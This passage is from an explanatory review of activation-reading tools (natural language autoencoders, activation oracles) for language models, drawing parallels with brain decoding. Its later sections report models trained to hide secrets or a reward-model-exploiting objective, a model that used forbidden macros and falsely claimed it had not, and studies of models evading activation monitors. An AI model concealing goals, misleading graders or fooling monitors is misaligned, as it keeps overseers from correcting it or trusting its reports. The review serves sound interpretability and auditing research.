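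The adapter needs a lot of data from each new subject. Zhao and colleagues' full training set has 469,000 text samples and 950,000 question-answer pairs, and every layer needs its own adapter. When they withheld the activation, the reader still did fairly well on classification, presumably because it had learned what typical answers look like, but it was much weaker on facts and summaries.

### Maps between models

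A map that turns one model's activations into another's is the closest counterpart to functional alignment between people. Researchers run the same text through both models, as Tang and Huth played the same story to two people, then fit the map to pairs of activations from the same point in the text.

Such maps can move a linear probe without any labelled examples from the new model. Suppose a probe for model A computes $w \cdot h_A + b$, and a map from model B gives $h_A \approx M h_B + c$. Substituting one into the other gives

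$$w \cdot h_A + b \approx (M^\top w) \cdot h_B + (w \cdot c + b),$$

so $M^\top w$ is a probe for model B. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses this rule with maps fitted on neutral text. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, had earlier moved probes between two small models from the same family.

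Researchers have also transferred steering vectors between models. These are vectors added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Chen, Merullo and colleagues used a vector from a small Gemma model to make a larger Gemma model answer in another language. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also proposes steering large models with vectors from small ones, and *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) did this with Llama models, with similar effects in most cases. Steering is a useful check because the transferred vector has to change the new model's behaviour. Nobody ran a comparable test with the converters between people, which only predict one brain's responses from another's.

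*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds that the directions for concepts in different models match approximately after a rotation, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. Guo and colleagues found that the distances between brain responses to pairs of sentences were also similar across people, even when they heard the book in different languages.

Kim and colleagues used maps to move an entire NLA to other model families. Their system resembles SemDecoder, which gives each person a separate input layer into a common space:

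1. Four models process the same text. Because they split it into different tokens, the software uses only points where all four have a token boundary.
2. Each model gets a linear adapter into a shared space of 3,072 numbers and another one out of it. Training pulls activations for the same text together while keeping enough information to recover each original.
3. The shared space is then fixed. A new model joins by fitting only its own two adapters, on text without labels.
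4. To describe an activation, the software converts it through the shared space into a Qwen2.5-7B activation and runs that model's NLA unchanged.

They tested the descriptions by using a classifier to sort them into nine categories, such as maths, toxic comments and film-review sentiment. The classifier had been trained only on descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's own activations, and random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

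| Source of the activations | Sorted correctly | Similarity of rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B itself | 95.3% | 0.866 |
| SmolLM2 | 94.4% | 0.824 |
| Llama | 91.1% | 0.827 |
| Qwen3 | 90.2% | 0.820 |
| Falcon3 | 88.2% | 0.820 |
| OLMo (joined later) | 84.9% | 0.848 |

The categories come from different datasets, so a description can be sorted correctly even if it captures little more than the type of text. Still, the transfer worked well overall. Nearly all of OLMo's extra errors were in one category, sentiment, where the classifier recognised only 6% of the descriptions. A simple probe found sentiment in the shared space, so it was lost either in the mapping to Qwen's activations or in the wording of the descriptions. OLMo also had the highest rebuilding score of the five transferred models, so that score did not reveal the failure.

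Adding OLMo took about 10,000 matched points in the text. With 3,000, the software matched OLMo's activations to the right text 88 to 89% of the time, and with 10,000 it did so 99.6% of the time. Tang and Huth's 70 minutes of scanning produced about 2,100 matched scans and a much rougher result. The brain converter had to work with blurred, noisy recordings, while a model can produce 10,000 clean activations very quickly.

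But some models did not align. Before building the shared space, Kim and colleagues tried to fit a linear map between Llama and each of nine candidate models. For four of them, the map identified the right text among 4,096 options at least 98% of the time. For the other five, which included Gemma-3-4B and Yi-1.5-6B, the rate was below 5%. Using Qwen as the reference instead of Llama gave the same split.

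These five models may still represent text in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues' reader worked on Gemma-3-4B and a larger Yi model, using nonlinear adapters with far more training. One possible cause is outliers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that Gemma-3-27B occasionally produces activations much larger than the rest, and a few can badly distort a least-squares fit. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

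### What a map leaves out

A map from model A's activations to model B's could remove the information an auditor wants. The map is trained to predict model B's activations for the same text, so its training doesn't require it to keep anything that only model A represents.

In an invented example, model A's activation has two numbers. The first depends on the topic of the text, which model B also represents. The second is high when A represents its input as a likely test, and B has no equivalent. If the two numbers are unrelated, the map that best predicts B's activation gives the second number a weight of zero. An NLA for B would then describe the topic correctly but omit the possible test. A converter between brains has the same limitation, since it estimates how the reference participant would have responded and could lose a memory that only the new person has.

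An experiment by Kim and colleagues fits this account. They converted Llama's activation at the last token of a prompt, inserted it into the middle of Qwen, and had Qwen continue the text. When the prompt asked which AI model was answering, the output named Qwen. Across all pairs of different models, the next word matched what the receiving model would have produced on its own 72 to 88% of the time, well above the usual agreement between the two models. But the receiving model had processed the rest of the prompt itself, which could also explain these results.

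Fine-tuned versions of a model avoid this problem because a reader built for the original can take their activations without a map. An auditor who wants to find out what is unusual about a model is therefore better off with a reader built for that model or its original version than with one built for another model family.

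## Whether the descriptions are true of the model

Even a reader built for the model it is reading produces many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, then had a smaller Claude model split each description into claims and check them against the text. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) gives the accuracy of these claims as 64% for themes, 28% for named people and things, and 24% for finer details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA got the subject right but also named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

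The Texas decoder made similar mistakes when it produced text about alcohol during a story about cigarettes. The causes probably differ, because that decoder had only a blurred scan, while an NLA receives the whole activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims recurring across several tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore read descriptions for themes and repeated points and put little weight on any single statement. Neighbouring activations have a lot in common, though, so repetitions of a claim are not independent pieces of evidence.

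More training did not make the descriptions more truthful. In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as rebuilding improved. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs on three smaller open models and found that the rate rose. They also checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it, with the highest rate for the smallest model. The results may differ because Claude models are larger, but the two teams also used different judges and definitions of a false claim.

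### Editing a description to change the output

If a description captures something the model uses, then changing the description and converting it back into an activation should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a rhyme. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a couplet. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then passed both versions through the rebuilder $R$ and added the difference to the model's real activation $h$:

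$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The original second line ended in "a starving rabbit", and the new one in "a ferocious mouse". The change worked about half the time. When it was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared completely, but some new endings were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the rebuilt one had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on the older Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

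Adding a vector for "mouse" might make the word "mouse" more likely whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in the prompt and added the resulting difference at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The original behaviour was fragile, since small changes to the prompt could reverse it and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

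Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the edit changed the model's choice but doubt that it revealed a belief. The added vector contains the meaning of the edit, so the model may have responded much as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. If so, the experiment mainly shows that the rebuilder can turn English into a useful vector, and provides less evidence about whether the original description was true. The comparison with a random vector does not rule out this explanation. A stricter control would be to build the vector from two sentences that the NLA never produced, one about a reward and one about a penalty, and see whether it worked just as well.

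### Why good rebuilding doesn't require true claims

NLA training rewards the describer $D$ when the rebuilder can recover the activation from its text. That can happen even if the text is false. Suppose that a describer calls every legal text a recipe and every recipe a legal text, and that the rebuilder has learned the same swap. More generally, let $s$ be any one-to-one swap of descriptions, and define a new pair by

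$$D'(h) = s(D(h)), \qquad R'(z) = R(s^{-1}(z)).$$

Then $R'(D'(h)) = R(D(h))$ for every activation, so the swapped pair has the same rebuilding error as the original pair. Only the initial summaries and the penalty for drifting keep the words close to their usual meanings.

Zhang and Turner tried something close to this swap. They trained one NLA on Qwen2.5-7B normally. For another, they had Claude write false summaries for the first stage of training.

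| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the summaries | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after all training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the summaries | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after all training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Over 99% of the claims from the NLA that started from false summaries were implausible, yet it ended up rebuilding activations almost as well as the normal NLA. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA's claims less plausible.

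But Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly in the false summaries, and that word matters a great deal for rebuilding the activation. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA using only the final paragraph of each summary, which covers the last token, it still explained 67% of the variance. A small amount of true information may therefore account for most of the variance explained. Their NLAs were also much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, even though they explained more of the variance.

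Training did remove useless text. In another run, every initial summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared from the descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 training steps, presumably because it took up space and was the same for every activation. A false detail can remain if it varies with the activation in a way the rebuilder can use. In an example from Lek and colleagues, the text gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA's description contains "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Both names are wrong, but the surnames resemble "Grizzell" enough that they may well have helped the rebuilder.

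### A test with almost identical descriptions

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how well a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B could tell a true description from a false one. The study used the NLA's own rebuilder as the judge. For a description $c$ and an activation $h$, the score was

$$\cos(R(c), h),$$

so a description scored well if the rebuilt activation pointed in nearly the same direction as the real one. This should favour the NLA, because a human reader can't compare a description with the activation directly.

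In the easy version, each of 40 activations came with its own description and eight descriptions of other conversations. The right description won all 320 comparisons. In the hard version, another language model rewrote the right description to make one, two or four of its claims false while barely changing the rest of the wording. One rewrite only changed "trademark" to "copyright". The original won only 56 to 64% of these comparisons, where guessing would win 50%.

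The geometry explains why. The activation rebuilt from an original description was already about 22 degrees away from the real one. Changing a single word moved it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. The new error was therefore roughly

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06 \text{ degrees},$$

an increase of only 0.06 degrees. Using the description of a different conversation increased the error by nearly 24 degrees. Even a light rewording that kept every claim the same increased it by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much as the false claim did. The score depends mostly on how much the wording changes, and a false claim can be a very small change.

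Having an outside model reword the descriptions usually did little damage, and the reworded descriptions still picked out the right activation among 40 about 95% of the time. These results don't support the objection that the rebuilder works only with the describer's private way of writing.

The exact percentages are less certain. The result for one false claim was 60.2%, from 35 conversations, with a 95% interval of 47 to 73%. More importantly, Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's original description was true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from the released NLA for this model were false or unsupported, so many of the comparisons may have been between two false claims. If half of them were, and the judge scored 50% on those, an overall score of 60% would mean 70% on the rest. The NLA may therefore be better at recognising true claims than the 60% score suggests, though still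 far worse than it is at recognising the right conversation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a weak signal of the same kind. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed rebuilding more than deleting a false one. But the difference was noisy, and deleting a false claim related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld argue that this is expected if the rebuilder responds to closeness in meaning, since true claims about a text are usually the closest.

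### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld make the argument more generally. They imagine a description stating that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, and the second explains what it does. If the first part is enough to rebuild the activation, deleting the second part or replacing it with a false explanation will not change the score. If the second part does affect the score, it does so by changing how close the rebuilt activation is to the real one, whether or not the explanation is correct.

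Their standard for a good test is an intervention. When researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, an analysis of its internals suggested that it first represented "Texas" and then produced "Austin". When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The explanation predicted this result, and the prediction would have failed if the feature had played some other role. A description can get a good rebuilding score without predicting the effect of any such change.

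So a high rebuilding score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true. That doesn't mean the explanations are usually wrong, and some have led to discoveries that researchers could confirm. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned a Russian-speaking user long before the model wrote any Russian. This led researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

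### Rewards that reduce false claims

Lek and colleagues tried to repair the training objective itself. A standard rebuilder has to produce a single best guess, which wastes some kinds of information. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but the average of right and left is zero, so it gives no help in choosing one direction. In general, if all activations and guesses have length 1, the lowest achievable error is

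$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit description $z$. Here the average is zero with or without the word "horizontal", so the describer gets no reward for it.

Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the rebuilder a noisy copy of the activation,

$$x = a h + b\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $a$ and $b$ set how much of the copy is signal and how much is noise. The rebuilder has to remove the noise with the help of the description. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" settles the matter. The describer earns its reward for how much it helps across many noise levels.

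The table shows the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support.

| Model | Anthropic's released NLA | Standard method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | None tested | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as the standard method's for classifying the text, with accuracy within one percentage point on all three models. They were slightly worse on two of the three for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Most of their claims were still unsupported. Flow-NLA mainly prevented the increase in false claims that standard training causes, keeping the rate near or below its level after the initial summaries.

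It is also unclear why the method works. The swap of legal texts and recipes would go undetected in a Flow-NLA too, because a rebuilder that has learned the swap can remove noise just as well. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward does not guarantee that the text supports the claims.

A more direct fix is to reward accurate claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, published in November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 grade descriptions against the text and several continuations the subject model might write. When they used the grades as a reward throughout training, false claims fell but the descriptions became vague. For an announcement by a university's Korean language programme, the standard NLA invented the names of two universities, while the NLA trained with the extra reward mentioned only an "academic event or presentation announcement"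 involving Korean language or culture. Using the reward for just 50 steps after the normal 500 worked better. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and the descriptions were only slightly vaguer. However, the descriptions also became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had inserted.

However, the grader ignored any claim it could not check, including claims about the model's inner state, so the repair gives no direct reason to trust a statement about what the model wants or suspects. It could even mislead readers who assume that an NLA that gets details of the text right is equally accurate about the model.

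Stopping the standard training earlier would help with only some audits. The decline that Bazzani and Mossing saw on maths problems and book dates began after about 100 steps, but descriptions kept getting better at revealing secret words and inserted concepts for most of the run. The describer has only about 150 tokens, so it may leave out information that helps an auditor to make room for information that helps the rebuilder.

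Denamganaï proposes training NLAs to distinguish true descriptions from similar false ones, which would directly reward a skill they lack, but has not tried it. The training would still require descriptions known to be true.

### Activation oracles in practice

An auditor's question to an oracle can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their oracles about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks. The oracle invented an explanation about how memorable a brand name was. They found such errors harder to interpret than an NLA's, because an oracle can build a plausible answer around the wording of the question. An NLA that mentions a Russian-speaking user unprompted is better evidence than an oracle that answers "yes" when asked whether the user speaks Russian.

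People who have tried oracles on safety-related tasks also complain that the answers are often too vague to be wrong. An oracle may say that a model is "uncertain about the calculation" in the middle of a difficult calculation, which is easy to guess without an oracle. Even a specific and correct answer may come from the text around the activation, since much of an oracle's training consists of recovering nearby words. One way to check is to compare the oracle's answers on identical phrases that a model wrote in different circumstances, for instance when a problem was complete and when it was missing a piece of information. In an informal test of this kind, the oracle nearly always gave the same answer in both cases.

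The reader may also answer from what it learned in training instead of from the activation. Denamganaï cites a 2026 paper by Millicent Li and colleagues, which found that tools of this kind often report their own information instead of the subject model's. This is another effect of the language prior, and it is harder to notice because a reader that started as a copy of the subject learned the same facts, so its guesses will often be right. Running the reader with a blank activation would show how much it can answer without information from the subject.

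### Checking claims about beliefs

Researchers can score a brain decoder against the story they played to the volunteer. They can likewise check an activation reader's claims against the text the model processed, and nearly all the error rates above come from doing so. But an auditor can read that text without an NLA. The useful claims are about what the model believes or intends, and researchers usually have nothing to check those against.

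Brain decoding also has this problem when it moves beyond heard stories. The team that recorded free inner speech from motor cortex could not tell whether the decoded words matched what the participants had thought. Asking people afterwards is only a partial check. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2005 experiment in which volunteers chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the photographs, and many volunteers then gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. These explanations sounded much like explanations of real choices, and the experimenters could tell they were false only because they had recorded the original choice.

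Researchers have had to check descriptions of a model's beliefs indirectly. To find out whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was taking a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the descriptions mentioned an evaluation. By this measure, the model showed suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 it never wrote that it suspected a test. Only two of 50 real coding sessions counted, and both were about designing evaluations. The measure also fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and rose or fell as expected when they added vectors that push the model towards or away from thinking about tests.

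These results are good evidence that the NLA detects something that differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld point out that this could be how artificial the prompt looks or the format of a benchmark, rather than a belief about being tested. The percentages also don't measure how strongly the model believes anything. On a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA showed less suspicion than the model expressed openly, probably because none of the 50 sampled tokens came from the relevant passage.

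Researchers can sometimes establish why a model gave an answer and check the NLA's description against that. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a multiple-choice question with a wrong option marked as correct. If the model chose that option, they removed the mark and asked again. A correct answer the second time meant the model had been following the hint, and a repeated mistake meant it had simply been wrong. No one can run this test on a person, who would remember the first attempt.

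NLAs did not improve at this task after the first 100 training steps, and none of the changes to the method helped much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done under a different prompt. They cite another 2026 study in which NLAs and several similar tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

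NLAs did better at revealing information that the model had but could not report. Qwen3-8B was usually more accurate about a writer's age group, native language or historical period when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the writer's text. The correct answers came from each text collection's records, so this is unusually solid evidence that the descriptions contain true information missing from the model's direct answers.

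For hidden goals, such records exist only when researchers have planted the goal themselves. Šekrst and Geld therefore want reports to separate the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that explains it, and to label the explanation a hypothesis until it passes an independent test. As an easy first step, they suggest editing the explanation and checking whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, the rebuilding score is no evidence for the explanation. If it does, researchers can add the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's activations and check whether the model behaves as the explanation predicts.

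## Models that keep a secret, and models that might resist being read

Several teams have trained models to keep a secret and then looked for it in the activations. Because the researchers planted the secret, they can check a reader's output against it. In these tests, the model withholds the secret from its written answers. To resist a reader, a model would have to change its activations so that the reader no longer worked. People can both withhold and resist. The participants who counted silently said nothing aloud, but a decoder still picked up the counting. The volunteers who named animals in the scanner changed the brain activity that the decoder needed.

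### A word the model never writes

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on 20 versions of a small Google model, Gemma-2-9B, that another team had trained to play a guessing game. Each version gives the user hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but must never write it. The word was also missing from the training data, so the model had to work it out from the hints. The researchers asked a version for its word, got a harmless reply, and then asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle had trained only on activations from the original Gemma.

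It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. A blind guess would almost never be right, so the word must have come from the activations. But an auditor would get a wrong word four times out of five, with no sign that it was wrong. Using only the activation at the start of the model's reply worked noticeably better, though an auditor who doesn't know the answer can't tell which token is best.

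Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, offer a partial remedy. An oracle in their tests named the secret word from a single token 46.6% of the time. They then took ten answers for each case and accepted a word only if at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, and the word was right in 94.3% of them. An auditor would probably prefer a rare answer that is nearly always right. However, checking for agreement can't catch a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

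Some secrets can be uncovered by prompting alone. In another of Karvonen and colleagues' tests, a model followed an encoded instruction that it would not reveal. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. Prompting the model to complete a sentence like "The secret is..." worked better than either.

### A concealed objective

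Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried NLAs on a model that was hiding more than a single word. This version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had a hidden motive for dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Its creators first trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

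The auditor was another AI model, which could talk to the suspect and use various tools. To win, it had to discover that the suspect knew its habits exploited flaws in reward models. Anthropic reports that, without access to the suspect's training data, auditors won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor provoked one of the habits and found it described in the NLA's output as a known reward-model bias.

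The NLA was not trained on the invented documents, but it started as a copy of the suspect, so its weights contained what the suspect had learned from them. Some of its descriptions may therefore have come from those weights rather than from the activation. An audit can still use such descriptions, because they are also evidence of what the suspect learned. They are weaker evidence that the suspect was thinking about reward models at that moment. An NLA built from the original Haiku 3.5 would help to separate the two sources.

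The NLAs did not help auditors find significantly more of the odd habits. They also gave no advantage when auditors could search the text containing the invented documents, because a search for "reward model" found the fake study almost immediately. NLAs are therefore most useful when the revealing data is missing or too rare to find, though auditors still failed at least 85% of the time in those cases.

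### Unspoken suspicion of a test

On several evaluations, the NLA showed that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but never said so, although nobody had trained it to hide this suspicion. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions showed awareness of a test in 16% of transcripts from an evaluation of destructive actions during coding, and on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark. They showed it in less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

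These percentages probably cover different states. Some descriptions of SWE-bench activations mentioned the benchmark by name, and a model can recognise a well-known set of problems without suspecting a trap. A model that doesn't mention this recognition may not be hiding it either, since a programmer fixing a bug has no reason to remark that the bug looks familiar. A case involving Claude Mythos Preview looks more like concealment. The task forbade macros, a kind of coding shortcut, but the model used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The NLA descriptions presented that line as a way to mislead the grader.

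An easier way to find out whether a model suspected it was being tested is to ask it afterwards. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on this. The question prompts the model to reread the whole conversation and notice clues it had missed, and a dishonest model may not answer truthfully. An NLA gets only one activation, so it has less information from which to infer a test itself, and its training rewards it for describing the activation fully, regardless of what the model would have said.

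That protection is only partial. Anthropic gives a related example in which a model's activations represent several facts about a user, but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to identify users' backgrounds might draw that conclusion itself and report it as the model's belief. An NLA could similarly infer from a few test-like features that the model suspects a test, even if the activations don't represent that suspicion.

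### Refusing can leave less to read

The guessing-game models keep their word secret, but they have to represent it somehow to give hints about it, as with "moon". A model that refuses to discuss its secret may not need to represent it at that moment. To compare the two, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained ten versions of Qwen3-8B to give hints and ten to refuse. An oracle trained on the original model then tried to name the word. The table shows their average results for each group.

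| What the model was doing | Trained to hint | Trained to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a request for a hint | 93% | 36% |
| Told to think of the word without revealing it | 66% | 20% |
| Responding to a demand for the word | 58% | 0.4% |
| Doing an unrelated task | 0% | 0% |

When the second group of models was told to give the word, the oracle was right once in 250 attempts. These models had been trained only to refuse, not to defeat a reader, but the training still removed almost everything the oracle could use.

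The most likely explanation for the oracle's failure is that a refusing model hardly represents the word at the layer the oracle reads. A person can likewise decline to answer a question without calling the answer to mind. A separate method, based on how training had changed the activations, mostly did no better than chance at finding the word during these refusals. Simple classifiers identified each model's secret almost perfectly, but they were trained on other activations from the same models and may have been identifying the model rather than the secret.

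Withholding a secret and resisting being read are easy to separate in principle, but training a model to withhold can also change its activations. The earlier successes with models that hint at their secrets therefore don't show whether a reader would work on models that don't, which should worry an auditor most. The auditor can choose the question, though, and asking the refusing models for a hint instead of the word raised the oracle's success from almost nothing to about a third.

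### What a model can't refuse, and what training can change

Unlike a person, a model can't refuse to have its activations recorded, so its developer can always build a new reader if the old one stops working.

Repairing an old reader can take little work. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that linear probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. The activations still contained the information, but it was arranged differently. A matrix and an offset, fitted to pairs of old and new activations without labels, restored the probes in all nine cases. Speech decoders use the same kind of correction when an implant's signals drift from day to day.

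But training an oracle on secret-keeping models can also make it worse at reading them. Bersia and Gaintseva trained new oracles on activations from these models, expecting the oracles to become specialists. They tested the oracles on hints from the models in the hinting group that had trained only on the game. The original oracle named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret named it only 35% of the time.

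A probe could still find the secret word in the retrained oracles' activations, and undoing the extra training in some of the middle layers partly restored their ability to name it. I suspect the oracles learned to ignore the word. It was present in the activations throughout their training, but the training questions were about other things, so mentioning it would never have helped. Retrained oracles also often gave a wrong word confidently, and checking whether ten answers agree might not reveal the error.

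An auditor looking for an unknown secret has no correct answers to train on, unlike someone retraining a brain decoder on a resisting listener. If a model has had only light further training, it seems safer to keep a reader built for the original version and use any retrained reader as a second check.

Training also creates a risk that has no close parallel in brain scanning, because whoever trains a model can change how it represents things. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) reports that models trained to evade activation monitors were detected less often, even by monitors they had not encountered in training. Success at reading an ordinary model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the same method would work on a model whose training had rewarded hiding.

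People can change their own brain activity to some extent. In decoded neurofeedback, a volunteer lies in a scanner and sees a circle whose size depends on a classifier's reading of their brain activity. They try to make the circle larger without knowing what the classifier measures, and over many trials they learn to produce the pattern it rewards. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) points out that this usually takes hours or days, long enough for lasting changes in the connections between neurons. That makes neurofeedback closer to training a model than to giving it an instruction. Training is more direct, though, because it can adjust every weight in a model, while the volunteer has only the circle as a guide.

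### Could a model resist without training for it?

The same 2025 paper concluded that models could control their activations with no change to their weights. The models saw sentences labelled according to a probe's score, then had to write a new sentence with a given label. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that a model can do this just by continuing the pattern. If sentences about helping people get a 1, a new sentence about helping people will probably get a 1 too, and the model can write it without access to its own activations.

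Their test removed that option by making the model repeat one fixed sentence 50 times. After each repetition, the model received a score that it was supposed to raise. The score came from a probe for a property such as positive sentiment, but in some sessions the researchers reversed it, and in others they used random numbers. On the sentiment test, the probe's reading tended to rise whether the score was real, reversed or random, so most of the change was unrelated to the feedback. Across four open models, some effects of the feedback were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent.

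Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, ran a larger version in October with ten open models and 42 different scores. Let $y$ be the reading after some number of repetitions. They measured control as

$$C = \left(y_{\text{raise}} - y_{\text{raise}}^{\text{random}}\right) - \left(y_{\text{lower}} - y_{\text{lower}}^{\text{random}}\right),$$

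where "raise" and "lower" are the two instructions and "random" marks sessions with meaningless scores. If a long conversation pushes every reading up by three points, those points cancel. $C$ is positive only if real feedback helps the model move the reading in the direction it was told to.

Seven models showed no control over the readings. The other three, Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, moved them up to two points apart on a 100-point scale. When models could write their own sentences, Gemma-4-31B moved its score by 24 points. But its sentences moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so it was probably just good at working out which sentences scored well.

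The researchers then tested whether eight models could fool safety monitors. The models repeated a sentence that a monitor would flag, such as a false statement for a truthfulness monitor, and tried to raise or lower its score. None learned to lower it. Qwen3.5-27B learned to raise it, but only when it didn't know how the score worked. A higher score makes the monitor more likely to flag the model, so this would not help a model hide something. Letting the models reason in writing first did not help.

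There are still reasons to expect more resistance from future models. The three models that showed some control are fairly large and come from recent families, while smaller models from two of the same families showed none. Size can't be the whole explanation, because two older or unrelated models with about 32 billion parameters also showed none. The study didn't include the strongest commercial models, which may have more control. Baldelli and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Kowalski and colleagues in which models copied a sentence while following an instruction not to think about some concept. With only that instruction and no feedback, the concept became so faint in their activations that probes missed it in most trials. Future models could conceivably have a motive to resist too, since some leading models already behave differently when they believe nobody is watching.

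On the other hand, a model in normal use doesn't receive a monitor's score, so it couldn't learn by trial and error as these models tried to. It would also have to keep using whatever it was hiding, and suppressing a plan while carrying it out is much harder than suppressing a concept while copying an unrelated sentence. A model can write innocent-looking reasoning just by producing the right words, but to fool an activation monitor it has to change representations that the task may depend on.

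I think deliberate resistance is unlikely to be a serious problem for monitors of today's models that haven't been trained to resist, though the evidence comes from models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. Training that makes a secret harder to read as a side effect is a more immediate concern, because developers routinely train models to refuse. Some information may also be hard to put into words even when a model isn't resisting. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to name the trigger, even though other tools can detect it.

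### Training a model to be readable

If training can make a model harder to read, it could also make one easier to read. Dingeto proposed this in July 2026 under the name RECAP. The developer chooses some content that should stay readable, such as which words from a list occurred in the recent text. While the model trains, small linear predictors try to recover that content from its activations, and the model is penalised when they fail. Training minimises

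$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{readable}}(\theta, \phi),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\phi$ for the predictors' weights. The first term is the usual error in predicting text, the second is the predictors' error, and $w$ sets how much readability counts.

The closest human counterpart to a model that cooperates with its decoder is the user of a speech implant, who wants the decoder to work. But the model cooperates because its developer built it to, not because it chooses to.

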